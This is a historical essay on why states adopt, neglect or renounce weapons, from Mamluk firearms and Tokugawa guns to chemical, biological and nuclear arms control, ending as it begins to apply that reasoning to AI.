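The Mamluks ruled Egypt and Syria from 1250 to 1517. The sultan and his commanders bought them as boys north of the Black Sea and in the Caucasus, and had them trained for years as cavalrymen. David Ayalon's *Gunpowder and Firearms in the Mamluk Kingdom* (1956) made them the standard example of an elite that resisted a new weapon and suffered for it.

Ayalon dated the Mamluks' first certain use of artillery to the late 1360s, some forty years after Europe's and, on the evidence he had, about sixty years before the Ottomans'. He wrote that by the middle of the fifteenth century they saw clearly that guns would revolutionise war, yet they never made guns decisive in battle or respected in their army. He attributed this partly to a "socio-psychological antagonism to firearms". A soldier of the time could not load a handgun on horseback, so a Mamluk who took one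 up would have had to dismount and give up the horsemanship that placed him in the ruling class. The guns went to men of low status instead, and in 1516 and 1517 the Ottomans destroyed the sultanate.

More recent historians have attacked nearly every step of this argument. *Mounted Archery and Firearms* points out that Ayalon never examined whether the Mamluk bow was inferior to the Ottoman gun. According to Albrecht Fuess, in *The Memory of Arabs* (2020), a professional archer could shoot six arrows a minute, while a gunner could fire one shot at most and was less accurate. Guns pierced metal better, and a gunner needed only a week's training, while an archer needed years. Much of the gun's advantage, then, was that a ruler could turn almost anyone into a gunner. This helped a sultan who was short of horsemen, but it also made the horsemen easier to replace.

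The Mamluks adopted handguns after facing a rival that used them. Between 1485 and 1491 they fought the Ottomans in what is now southern Turkey and faced large numbers of Janissaries, the Ottoman slave infantry, many of whom carried guns. In 1490 Sultan Qaytbay sent his own gunmen to the front, among them sons of Mamluks. His son and successor had a unit of about 500 black slaves with guns, who helped him survive two revolts in 1497. In February 1498, according to a chronicler whom Fuess cites, the young sultan let the unit's commander wear clothes reserved for the elite and marry a white slave. The Mamluks killed the commander and fifty of his men, and the sultan promised to sell the rest.

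This episode is good evidence that the new weapon threatened the social order, though the quarrel was about rank, race and money as well as guns. But the quarrel did not end the gun units. The governor of Damascus raised one that same year, and in 1503 Sultan Qansuh al-Ghawri sent 500 black slaves with guns to Arabia. He later created another unit to fight the Portuguese in the Red Sea. His difficulty was getting materials, because Egypt had little timber, copper or iron. From 1507 he received wood and copper from the Ottomans, who conquered him nine years later. In 1509 he had stones from Aqaba smelted in the hope of finding copper, but got almost none.

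Agoston (2013) observes in *War-Winning Weapons?* that general histories often list the Ottoman victories among the battles that firearms decided. Robert Irwin disputes this view in a chapter of Winter and Levanoni's *The Mamluks in Egyptian and Syrian politics and society* (2004). At Marj Dabiq in Syria, in August 1516, the Ottomans had the larger army. The Mamluk sultan, who was about eighty, died during the battle, a senior commander led his men off the field, and other horsemen stopped to loot. Even so, at noon the Mamluks still looked likely to win. Irwin thinks the Ottoman cannon caused more panic than damage, although the Mamluk cavalry could not break through the chained wagons that protected the guns. Fuess gives Ottoman firepower more credit than Irwin does.

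The last sultan, Tuman Bay, brought more than a hundred cannon to Raydaniyya, near Cairo, in January 1517. The Ottomans went round his entrenchments and attacked the guns from behind. Irwin thinks Tuman Bay trusted artillery so much that he fought too passively, which is almost the opposite of Ayalon's explanation. Irwin also distrusts Ayalon's main source, Ibn Zunbul, who was probably a child at the time of the conquest and wrote something closer to a historical novel than a chronicle.

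Ottoman horsemen disliked guns too. When the commander Rustam Pasha gave his cavalry muskets in 1552, many broke or lost them. The men complained that the powder dirtied their uniforms, and they persuaded him to let them go back to bows. The Ottomans could tolerate this dislike because they had a separate infantry corps to carry the guns. They also had advantages in intelligence, leadership, supply and discipline, which *Firearms and Military Adaptation* lists among the causes of their successes.

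Mamluk pride probably affected who carried the guns, and perhaps how many there were, but it did not keep the state from adopting them. Because the Mamluks had adopted guns, the fall of the sultanate does not show that competition destroys states that refuse a powerful weapon.

### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

Portuguese traders brought the matchlock gun to Japan in 1543, during a long civil war between regional lords. Japanese gunsmiths copied it and improved it, adding features such as a cover that let a soldier fire in the rain. By 1575, according to Kirkus Reviews (1979), guns had prevailed over swords. The review summarises Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun*. Perrin, an American professor of English, argued that the Japanese turned away from guns after 1637 and did without them until Commodore Perry's American warships arrived in 1853.

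Perrin gave several reasons why Japan turned away from guns. The samurai, a very large warrior class, wore swords as a mark of rank and hated a weapon that let a farmer kill them. Guns were also associated with foreigners and Christianity. And because the islands were hard to invade, the country could do without the best weapons. The Tokugawa shoguns, who had won the civil wars, restricted guns by licensing gunmakers and limiting what they could sell. *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, a blog post by lupusyonderboy on Perrin's book, quotes a simpler explanation: once the regional lords could not get guns, the shoguns had no need to make more.

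In a passage quoted by the Nippon Foundation, Perrin offered Japan as a model for a world trying to control nuclear weapons. He also thought the story proved that an economy without growth could support a prosperous and civilised life. In *A Giant Step Back*, a review for Perrin's own college magazine, Watt (1979) enjoyed the history but could not see how it proved the point about growth.

The history is also doubtful. Enomoto, who has studied Japanese gun control, notes that most writing in English relies heavily on Perrin, while Japanese historians have severely criticised his argument and dismissed it. The historian David Howell showed in 2009 that farmers under the Tokugawa owned guns in large numbers, mostly to protect their crops from wild animals. The lords also kept guns in their armouries. Japan therefore kept its guns but stopped fighting large wars with them and largely stopped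 improving them, so many of its soldiers still had matchlocks when Perry arrived.

Even this more modest version is useful evidence, because the outside threat changed while the weapon and the warrior class stayed much the same. During the civil wars, a lord who neglected guns risked losing his lands to a neighbour who adopted them, and guns spread within a few decades. After the last rebellion of the period ended in 1638, Japan had no major war at home or abroad for two centuries, and its guns hardly changed. A matchlock could kill a man as easily in 1650 as in 1600, so its destructive power cannot explain the difference.

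When Western warships brought the threat back, the shogunate and the lords quickly bought modern rifles and cannon. The government that took power in 1868 introduced conscription in 1873. In 1876 it ended the samurai's hereditary stipends and forbade most of them to wear swords in public, and the next year its conscripts defeated a samurai rebellion. Most of its leaders were samurai themselves, and they abolished their own class's privileges because they thought Japan could not otherwise remain independent.

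In Japan, the Tokugawa victory brought peace but also created a government with a strong interest in keeping guns from its vassals, so it is hard to say how much of the stagnation came from the lack of a foreign enemy and how much from control at home. Events after 1853 suggest that the lack of a foreign enemy mattered more. Egypt fits this pattern, since the sultans formed their gun units during a war with the Ottomans and kept them despite the killings of 1498.

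Both cases support the pressure version of the claim. A ruling group could neglect a socially inconvenient weapon if it had no rival, but usually not otherwise. The Tokugawa had no rival with better guns, so Japan is a poor model for nuclear disarmament among rivals. Rivalry made the Mamluks want firearms, but they were still short of the copper needed to make them.

### Prussia copies the French army

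Prussia had to change more than its weapons. In October 1806 Napoleon defeated its army in a single day, in the battles of Jena and Auerstedt. The two sides had similar muskets and cannon, but the Revolution had let France conscript soldiers in huge numbers and promote officers of humble birth. Like the American rebels whom Engels described, French soldiers could fight in loose order with less risk of desertion. Prussia relied on peasants bound to their lords and on foreign mercenaries. Its officers, mostly nobles, held the ranks together with drill and flogging.

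Copying the French army therefore required changing the relationship between the state and its people. A royal edict of 1807 abolished hereditary serfdom, effective in 1810. In 1808 the reformers opened the officer corps to commoners and restricted flogging. They created the Landwehr, a citizen militia, in 1813 and made military service universal in 1814. Prussia had lost about half its territory after Jena and had only about five million people left, yet it fielded more than 250,000 men against Napoleon in 1813.

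The political scientist Barry Posen used this case in his 1993 article "Nationalism, the Mass Army, and Military Power", which started from Waltz's idea of imitation. In his account, a mass army is strong because it can replace terrible losses and go on fighting. To do so, it needs soldiers who can read instructions and who care about the cause. Governments therefore had a military reason to teach literacy and patriotism, which they did through schools and the army itself. Nationalism is often seen as a cause of mass warfare, and Posen argued that it is also a result, because states spread it in order to fight such wars.

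If Posen is right, emulation can extend well beyond weapons to property law and schooling. This makes it harder to compare how different systems adopt the same innovation. Someone who looked only at Prussia in 1814 might conclude that it adopted a mass army because such an army suited a state with free peasants and a citizen militia, when Prussia had freed its peasants partly so that it could raise a mass army.

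Prussia did not become a copy of revolutionary France, however. The king promised a constitution but did not grant one. Once Napoleon was gone, conservatives worried about arming civilians under middle-class officers. The war minister, Hermann von Boyen, resigned in 1819 when the king reduced the Landwehr's independence. As in Japan, when the danger had passed, rulers reconsidered an innovation that clashed with the social order.

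Russia also fought Napoleon but changed far less than Prussia. It beat him in 1812 with an army of conscripted serfs who served for twenty-five years, helped by distance, winter and sheer numbers. It abolished serfdom only in 1861, after losing the Crimean War, and introduced universal service in 1874. Russia and Prussia converged over sixty years, as Posen's theory would predict, but in 1812 Russia had a different social order and much more land, and could survive without copying its rival.

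### Who can absorb a new weapon

These cases suggest that what adopters must do to use a weapon matters as much as its destructive power. *Cultural foundations of military diffusion* (2006) describes how states learn of military innovations, from the example of states that use them and through international networks, and examines why states still differ in what they adopt. Michael Horowitz offered an answer, adoption-capacity theory, in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). It holds that a state's ability to adopt an innovation depends on whether it can pay for it and whether its armed forces can reorganise to use it.

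The financial demand depends on the price of each unit and on whether the underlying technology has a civilian market, which usually makes it cheaper and easier to get. The organisational demand depends on how far an army or navy must change its training, its career paths and its view of its purpose. Horowitz expected these changes to be hardest for old organisations with a narrow view of their task, and easier for those that experiment often.

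An aircraft carrier is very expensive, and it is useless without aircraft, escorts, supply ships and crews who have practised landing on a moving deck, often at night. In the 1920s it also threatened the position of most admirals, who had made their careers in battleships and thought of carriers as scouts for the battle fleet.

Britain put the first carrier with a full-length flight deck, HMS *Argus*, into service in 1918. But the Royal Air Force controlled the navy's aircraft for most of the interwar period, and British naval aviation fell behind. The United States and Japan each had a carrier by the end of 1922. A 1926 American law reserved command of carriers for officers with aviation qualifications, so an ambitious officer could now reach high rank by flying. By 1942, when American and Japanese carriers fought battles in the Pacific without the opposing ships coming within sight of each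 other, every navy could see what carriers could do.

Very few countries built fleets around aircraft carriers. The Soviet Union, whose chief rival had the largest carrier force, relied on submarines and missiles that could sink carriers. Its first carrier for conventional jets entered service only around 1990. China commissioned its first carrier, built on an unfinished Soviet hull, in 2012 and then spent years learning to operate it. Several medium-sized countries bought small second-hand British carriers, but owning one such ship is very different from fighting a war with a carrier fleet.

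Horowitz's theory explains this better than a ranking of weapons by power would, because it predicts that states which cannot adopt an innovation will try to counter it or find an ally that has it. The table shows its predictions for different combinations of cost and organisational change. Suicide bombing, nuclear weapons and carriers are Horowitz's own cases, and the breech-loading rifle fits the remaining cell fairly well.

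| | Little organisational change | Much organisational change |
|---|---|---|
| Low cost | Most states adopt quickly (breech-loading rifle) | New or flexible organisations adopt, and older ones lag (suicide bombing by armed groups) |
| High cost | Rich or determined states adopt (nuclear weapons) | Very few adopt (carrier fleets) |

The atomic bomb may be one of the major weapons whose adoption depends least on differences between two societies, provided both can pay. A bomb project needs a great deal of money and a new scientific organisation, but the existing air force can drop the bomb. Prussia's mass army, by contrast, cost little per soldier but required a new social order. An argument that begins with the American and Soviet bombs will therefore tend to underestimate how much a political or economic system can affect the adoption of other innovations.

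The theory has weaknesses. Geography explains part of the carrier's limited spread, because a country that expects to fight on land has much less use for one. Organisational capacity is hard to measure in advance, so the theory risks the circular reasoning that Sagan criticised in security explanations of the bomb. Horowitz tried to avoid this by using measures that don't depend on the outcome, such as an organisation's age. These measures are rough, but they make it possible to prove the theory wrong.

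### The bomb and the chain of command

Adopting a weapon can also change a state. The political theorist Langdon Winner argued in "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" (1980) that some technologies require particular political arrangements, or at least suit some arrangements much better than others. His clearest example was the atomic bomb, which he thought was so lethal that whoever owns it must keep it under a centralised, rigid chain of command, closed to any influence that might make its use unpredictable. He thought this was true in any political system, and that democracies had to keep such habits of command from spreading into the rest of their politics.

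This claim about convergence differs from Waltz's. It implies that two rivals would grow alike even if neither copied the other's institutions, because the same weapon would require the same discipline from both. The United States and the Soviet Union did both put nuclear weapons under exceptionally tight control.

Winner's argument is more convincing about the need for control than about who must have it. In the 1950s President Eisenhower authorised some commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from Washington. British prime ministers leave sealed letters aboard missile submarines, telling the captain what to do if the government no longer exists. A state could also require several officials to agree before any launch. All these arrangements involve a strict hierarchy, but they distribute authority differently, and each government chose its own. The effect on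 the wider society is weaker still, since Britain and France have had the bomb for more than sixty years and remain democracies. The mass army changed Prussian society much more, because it needed the cooperation of hundreds of thousands of ordinary men, while a nuclear force needs relatively few people.

### Societies that took different paths

Egypt, Japan and Prussia each faced a weapon or method that others had already developed. Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, asks more broadly whether societies tend towards the same technologies at all. In *No True Scotland*, an essay in his series on the history of technology, he mentions Pacific islanders who navigated with stick charts, and Cahokia, which developed a complex and dominant hierarchical society without writing. He takes such cases as evidence that technology could have developed in more ways than people tend to assume.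 In a separate survey, he has collected about 160 possible cases of technologies that societies delayed, held back or abandoned, though he says many still need investigation.

A common objection is that these societies were premodern and so tell us little about modern states. Maas compares this to the "no true Scotsman" argument, which protects a generalisation by disqualifying every exception. If only societies that developed certain technologies count as real civilisations, it is true by definition that all real civilisations developed them.

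The economic historian Robert Heilbroner made a more serious version of the objection, arguing that technical change before capitalism was more a matter of chance because no market pressure guided it along a particular path. Maas replies that agrarian societies also innovated, and that historians disagree about what caused the Industrial Revolution, so they can't say which earlier technologies led towards it. Slower change may make the past easier to study, because the effects of one invention have time to appear before the next arrives. Maas accepts that recent cases may teach us more, but he doesn't think we should discard the older ones.

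Maas is right about the definitions, but his examples are limited as evidence against the claim that rivals become alike. The people of Cahokia had no neighboring rival who was using writing to defeat them, and societies out of contact can differ for centuries without contradicting the claim.

Premodern states that fought one another could copy weapons very quickly. In the 1420s the Hussites, who were Czech rebels, began chaining wagons together as a mobile fort for their gunners, and the Hungarians copied them. According to Fuess, the Ottomans first faced these wagon forts in 1443 and 1444, and nearly lost a war because they could not get past them. By 1448 they had their own. The Safavids of Iran lost to the Ottoman version in 1514 and used one to defeat the Uzbeks in 1528. Babur, the founder of the Mughal Empire, won at Panipat in India in 1526 with wagons that his commander had arranged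 in the Ottoman style. The wagon fort had spread from Bohemia to northern India in about a century, through societies with very different religions and forms of government, and without capitalism driving the spread.

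## Modern weapons that states gave up, banned or did not use

Poison gas spread between enemies much faster than the wagon fort had. On 22 April 1915, German soldiers near Ypres in Belgium opened thousands of cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas over the French lines. Britain released chlorine at Loos five months later, on 25 September. Republican France and tsarist Russia also adopted gas before the war ended.

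Gas was not especially destructive, however. By the usual estimate, it killed about 90,000 soldiers, roughly 1% of the war's military dead. Commanders wanted it because it might break the deadlock in the trenches, and once the enemy had it, they did not want to be without it. At Loos, some British gas drifted back over British troops. Masks soon made gas much less effective. The case supports the pressure version of the claim, but destructive power had little to do with why armies adopted gas.

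### Why armies held back in the Second World War

All the main European powers had adopted gas as a weapon in the Second World War, but none used it against another on a significant scale. The political scientists Price and Tannenwald write in *Norms and Deterrence* that nearly all scholars give the same reasons: each side threatened to reply in kind, governments and the public abhorred gas, and the armed forces had not prepared to fight with it.

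Fear of retaliation explains Germany's restraint better than moral feeling. German chemists had discovered nerve agents, which were far deadlier than any gas the Allies had, but Hitler's advisers told him the Allies probably had them too. The regime was murdering people with poison gas in its camps, so disgust at the method can hardly have held it back.

Fear of retaliation is a weaker explanation for why the United States did not use gas in the Pacific war. Price and Tannenwald point out that Japan posed no threat of retaliation in kind, and that gas would have worked very well against Japanese soldiers in caves and tunnels. President Roosevelt disliked the weapon and publicly ruled out using it first. Fear may still have played some part until Germany surrendered in May 1945, because an American gas attack in the Pacific could have led Germany to use gas in Europe.

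Price (1995), in *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo*, asked why chemical weapons carry a moral stigma when many other new weapons do not. He attributed much of the stigma to luck, in an account he and Tannenwald later summarised. Diplomats at The Hague banned asphyxiating shells in 1899, before anyone had developed one, largely because they thought the ban unimportant. After the First World War, chemical firms that wanted tariffs and officers who wanted to save their gas departments exaggerated the danger of future gas attacks, which frightened people into demanding a ban. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, pushed through a treaty banning gas against the advice of an expert subcommittee. The treaty never took effect, but it became the basis of the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which prohibits the use of gas in war but not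 its possession.

Price and Tannenwald argue that this history also explains why deterrence worked. Governments bombed one another's cities with incendiaries even though retaliation was certain, so their much greater fear of retaliation with gas needs explaining. By then, diplomats had set the use of gas apart as a limit that states did not cross. Legal and moral opposition had also kept armies from making gas a standard weapon, which is partly why they were unprepared for gas warfare.

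Price and Tannenwald reject the idea that the taboo on gas arose because it was useless, since armed forces often judged gas favourably. But a weapon that works well in caves may still not be worth training and equipping a whole army to use. They themselves note that gas is easier to defend against than any other recent offensive weapon.

The known uses of gas fit more than one explanation. Italy used it against Ethiopia in 1935–36, Japan against China, and Iraq against Iran in the 1980s, and in all three cases the enemy had little or no ability to retaliate with gas. Italy claimed that Ethiopia did not deserve to be ranked as a civilised nation, which fits Price and Tannenwald's view that the taboo was strongest among states that regarded one another as civilised.

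Wars against enemies who could not retaliate are a better test of whether fear of retaliation explains restraint. Price and Tannenwald list Korea, Vietnam, the French wars in Indochina and Algeria, and the Soviet war in Afghanistan as cases in which the stronger side did not use chemical weapons. Vietnam is only a partial example, because American forces used tear gas and herbicides there. But fear of retaliation cannot explain why they did not use lethal gas. The taboo against chemical weapons seems to have restrained some stronger states, in addition to the restraint that fear of retaliation produced between equals.

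### The chemical weapons ban and its violations

During the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union each kept tens of thousands of tonnes of chemical weapons, so the two systems had again adopted the same weapon. They agreed to give these weapons up only as their rivalry was ending. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans states from making or holding them, and international inspectors visit private chemical plants as well as military sites. In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the world's declared stocks, which had totalled more than 72,000 tonnes. Israel, Egypt and North Korea remain outside the convention.

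Syria was also outside the Chemical Weapons Convention in August 2013, when an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people near Damascus. In a guest post, Price (2013) argued that the attack was strengthening the taboo, because both sides denied responsibility and Syria was about to join the convention. International investigators later blamed the Syrian government for further attacks with sarin in 2017 and chlorine in 2018. Western governments have accused Russia of poisoning opponents with a nerve agent and of using a choking agent against Ukrainian troops, which Russia denies.

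A government may deny using gas to avoid sanctions or air strikes rather than out of respect for a norm. But Germany openly defended gas in 1915 as no crueller than artillery, and few governments would argue that now. *Segment from Rules of Engagement*, from the history programme BackStory, gives Price's view that people grew used to images of civilians killed by bombing but never to images of civilians choking on gas. The taboo makes using gas politically damaging, but Syria's rulers, who were fighting for survival, used it anyway.

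### Germ weapons in Washington and Moscow

In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the destruction of American stocks. The United States had been working on them since the Second World War, and large field tests in the 1960s suggested that aircraft could spread disease over a very wide area. Nixon's advisers thought the weapons were dangerous but too slow and unpredictable to be of much use, and that nuclear weapons already deterred an attack. They also worried that poor countries could copy such cheap weapons.

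This decision meets the conditions set earlier for refuting the sufficiency version, because the United States had the means, understood the weapon and faced a dangerous rival. A defender could reply, probably correctly, that it gave up germ weapons only because it had nuclear weapons. But that would mean that what matters to a state is deterring its enemies, and another very destructive weapon may add little to that.

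In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but provides for no inspectors. Soviet leaders then secretly expanded their programme. From 1973 they built up Biopreparat, an organisation that supposedly made civilian medicines and vaccines. At its height the whole programme may have employed about 60,000 people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 a leak of anthrax from a military plant in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people, and officials blamed tainted meat. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992.

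For about twenty years, two rivals with different systems made opposite choices about the same technology. This is the clearest exception to the convergence version, and it lasted too long to count as a difference in pace.

Soviet officials may have believed that the Americans were cheating. Ken Alibek, a senior manager at Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement. Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former American diplomat, has argued that American intelligence encouraged this belief by feeding Moscow false reports of a secret programme. Alibek found no secret programme when he visited the American sites in December 1991, but by his account his superiors still wanted a report that said there was one. Their suspicion had become useful to them, and it can't easily explain the size of the Soviet programme, since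 the Soviet Union could have answered a germ attack with nuclear weapons.

The interests of scientists and officials explain the programme's size better. Prominent Soviet biologists told the leadership that genetic engineering, which Western laboratories were developing in the early 1970s, would produce new weapons. Their argument brought money to a field that Stalin's government had badly damaged. Evangelista found that Soviet weapons programmes began at the top in response to foreign developments. This case only partly fits that pattern, because scientists took the initiative, though they used a foreign advance to persuade the leadership.

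American laboratories and officers had similar interests but were overruled. Secrecy is the most convincing reason for the difference. Journalists, members of Congress and independent scientists were already questioning the American programme in the late 1960s, which Soviet citizens could not do with theirs. In 1975 a Senate committee revealed that a CIA official had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin in defiance of Nixon's order. The Manhattan Project shows that a democracy can hide a very large programme during a world war, but hiding one for twenty years of peace, in breach of a treaty, would be much harder.

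The political system therefore seems to have mattered mainly by making it easier to cheat. It did not determine the choice by itself, because the same democracy had developed germ weapons for a quarter-century before giving them up.

### Larger bombs and smaller arsenals

Nuclear weapons are a more direct test of whether states want as much destructive power as they can get. The figures below come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*, except the average yields, which are the total megatons divided by the number of weapons. The department kept the number of weapons after 1961 secret.

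| Year | American nuclear weapons | Total megatons | Average megatons per weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 5,543 | 17,546 | 3.17 |
| 1960 | 18,638 | 20,491 | 1.10 |
| 1961 | 22,229 | 10,948 | 0.49 |
| 1964 | Secret | 16,944 | |
| 1974 | Secret | 8,325 | |
| 1994 | Secret | 2,375 | |

Between 1960 and 1961 the United States added about 3,600 nuclear weapons, but the total explosive yield of its arsenal fell by nearly half. By 1994 the total yield had fallen to less than 12 per cent of its peak, although the Soviet Union had been a nuclear rival for most of that time.

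The usual explanation is that weapons became more accurate. The distance at which a blast does a given amount of damage grows with the cube root of the explosive yield:

damage distance = constant × yield^(1/3)

A weapon that lands half as far from its target needs only an eighth of the yield to destroy it, because the yield needed varies with the cube of the distance. Late in the Cold War, a warhead launched from a submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened missile silo, and now it has about a 90 per cent chance. Lieber and Press add that accurate delivery allows strikes that would create almost no radioactive fallout. Designers gave up destructive power and gained military usefulness, although leaders may also be readier to use a less destructive weapon.

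Accuracy cannot explain the whole fall, because missiles do not become twice as accurate in a year. The drop in 1961 probably came from retiring a generation of very heavy bombs. Arms treaties and unilateral cuts explain much of the decline after the Cold War. The United States dismantled 11,683 warheads between 1994 and 2020, according to *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2021) from NNSA, the agency that maintains American warheads. The number of shorter-range weapons has fallen by more than 90 per cent since September 1991. The War Zone's *Current American Nuclear Warhead Inventory Numbers Revealed* puts the stockpile at 3,748 warheads in September 2023.

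Neither superpower deployed the largest bombs it could imagine. *An unearthly spectacle* (Wellerstein, 2021) describes how the physicist Edward Teller told American advisers in 1954 that his laboratory was designing a 1,000-megaton bomb called Gnomon, which would set off a 10,000-megaton bomb called Sundial. A later study suggested that a bomb of Sundial's size could start fires over an area about as large as France. The advisers were shocked, and the laboratory never tested either device. In 1959 the American air force postponed taking a position on 1,000-megaton weapons after its staff found that they might be feasible but were not desirable. Lethal fallout might have spread beyond the enemy's borders, and even a test might have been impractical.

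On 30 October 1961 the Soviet Union exploded the Tsar Bomba, the largest bomb in history, at 50 megatons, half its designed yield. American officials dismissed it as useless for war. By Wellerstein's figures, a 10-megaton bomb does medium damage out to 9.4 miles and a 100-megaton bomb out to 20.3 miles. The larger bomb damages about 4.7 times the area but has ten times the energy and roughly ten times the weight, so several smaller bombs of the same total weight do more damage.

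In private, American officials were more interested in very large bombs. Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers, had wanted a 60-megaton bomb since 1957, partly to break open bunkers inside mountains. A scientist at the Sandia weapons laboratory observed in 1962 that the military would feel good with a few such bombs in stock, although no known target justified them. In March 1963 the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, set a formal requirement for a very high-yield bomb. That summer the two superpowers agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and nobody could safely test such a bomb underground. The 25-megaton B-41 remained the largest weapon the United States deployed. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Megatonnage of U.S. Nuclear Arsenal* gives the number in service between 1960 and 1976 as more than 500.

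The Soviet test made Americans want something their own studies had judged unnecessary, which is good evidence of pressure from a rival. Even so, both sides, one with a market economy and the other with a planned one, chose to do without 100-megaton bombs, probably mainly because the bombs were not very useful. The test ban and Eisenhower's concern about public reaction probably contributed too.

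### Why arms control is rare

Governments spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2016. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why rivals do not agree to keep the same balance of power at lower cost. Fear of cheating is only part of the answer. A state could let inspectors in to show that it is complying, but they may also learn where its forces are weak. Coe and Vaynman call this the trade-off between transparency and security.

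In their model, one state promises not to arm and another watches it. An agreement without inspectors can last only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance of detecting it if it has not yet succeeded. S is the two sides' combined savings from the agreement, G is the cheat's gain from having the weapon, k is the cost of the attempt, and δ is the weight on the future. The left side is the reward a cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

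Suppose δ = 0.9, S = 2, G = 8 and k = 0.2. If secret arming has a 20 per cent chance of succeeding in each period, the watching state needs at least a 61 per cent chance of detecting it. If the weapon takes longer to build, so that the chance of success is 10 per cent, a 21 per cent chance of detection is enough. Weapons that are slow to build and hard to hide are therefore the easiest to limit.

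By the same logic, an agreement with inspectors requires a minimum level of openness. There is also a maximum, because a state that learns too much about its rival would do better to attack or arm than to keep the agreement. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no agreement is possible, even if both sides would benefit from one.

Coe and Vaynman tested this idea on several negotiations. Between the world wars the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in open dockyards where spies could count them. They could not agree on limits for armies or aircraft. Britain refused inspections partly because they would have revealed how few military supplies it had, and France might then have lost confidence in Britain's promises to protect it. In the early 1970s the superpowers could limit missiles in fixed silos because satellites could see them.

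The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 covered mobile missiles, which satellites could miss. American negotiators first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that they did not want Soviet inspectors in their most sensitive factories. The final agreement relied on narrower inspections. Inspectors used one device to check whether a missile leaving a factory was a banned type, without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

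Saddam Hussein faced a trade-off between proving that Iraq had stopped its weapons programmes and protecting himself from being overthrown. He had suspended the programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, because the office that had hidden the weapons also protected him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took his obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

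In this theory, a state's political and economic system can affect its arms choices in a way that counting adopters would miss. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to harm a state less if it has a free press and civilian firms own the relevant sites. Inspections would do much more harm to a government that keeps its economy secret and runs the factories through its army. Such a state may therefore find it harder to escape an arms race, even if it wants the weapon no more than its rival does.

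The biological convention is an awkward case for the theory, because states signed it without a reliable way to detect cheating. But the United States had already decided it did not want the weapons, so it needed no assurance to give them up, and the Soviet Union cheated, as the theory would predict. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines the related problem of limiting military technology without losing its civilian uses. A vaccine plant and a germ weapons plant need much of the same equipment, and agreements on AI would face a similar difficulty.

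Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races they studied account for almost 40 per cent of all arming in the past two centuries, though the trade-off may not have caused all of that arming. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, an article from Perry World House, points out that both sides must be seriously open to an agreement before its enforcement matters. New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) summarises a book in which Vaynman herself argues that changes of leadership and social unrest can make agreement possible. The INF Treaty also fits that view, because it followed Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power.

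### The treaties in late 2026

Most agreements that limited Russian and Western forces have collapsed, but most bans on whole types of weapon are still in force, at least formally.

| Agreement | What it limits | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963) | Nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water | In force |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1970) | The spread of nuclear weapons | In force, though North Korea has left and Iranian hardliners want to |
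| Biological Weapons Convention (1975) | All biological weapons | In force, still without inspectors |
| INF Treaty (1988) | Land-based missiles of intermediate range | Ended in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of cheating |
| Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty (1992) | Tanks, artillery and aircraft in Europe | Russia left in 2023, and NATO members suspended it |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1997) | All chemical weapons | In force, with accusations of violations |
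| Mine Ban Treaty (1999) | Anti-personnel mines | In force, but five European states have left |
| Open Skies Treaty (2002) | Allows observation flights over members' territory | The United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021 |
| New START (2011) | American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons | Expired in February 2026 |

Nuclear arms control was already precarious before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*. In 2023 Russia suspended its part in New START's transparency arrangements, and the treaty later expired without a successor.

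Some critics think such agreements were worth little. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American policy institute, argues that the United States rarely confronts violators because it wants to protect the negotiating process, and that it keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The INF Treaty partly supports this, since the United States publicly accused Russia of a violation in 2014 but stayed in the treaty for another five years. Before it failed, however, the treaty eliminated more than 2,600 missiles, and inspectors watched their destruction.

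Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the Mine Ban Treaty between December 2025 and February 2026. All five are democracies that border Russia, which never joined. Mines are far less destructive than most of the other weapons in the table, but they are cheap and help slow an invading army. These governments gave up mines when an invasion seemed unlikely and reclaimed the right to use them when that changed.

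## The argument from weapons to AI

### Who makes the argument

People who expect every country to adopt AI often reason as others do about the atomic bomb. They argue that AI will give great military and economic power to whoever has it, that rival governments can see this, and that a government that forgoes AI will be vulnerable to one that adopts it. They conclude that governments of every kind will adopt it.

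Amodei made this case in January 2026. He described the recipe for powerful AI as so simple that it almost emerges by itself from data and computing power, and he thought its creation was probably inevitable once people had invented the transistor. He argued that if one company didn't build it, others would nearly as fast. He saw no way to persuade authoritarian states to stop, because the technology is so valuable and nobody could enforce an agreement. He feared that if those states got ahead, they would subjugate the democracies.

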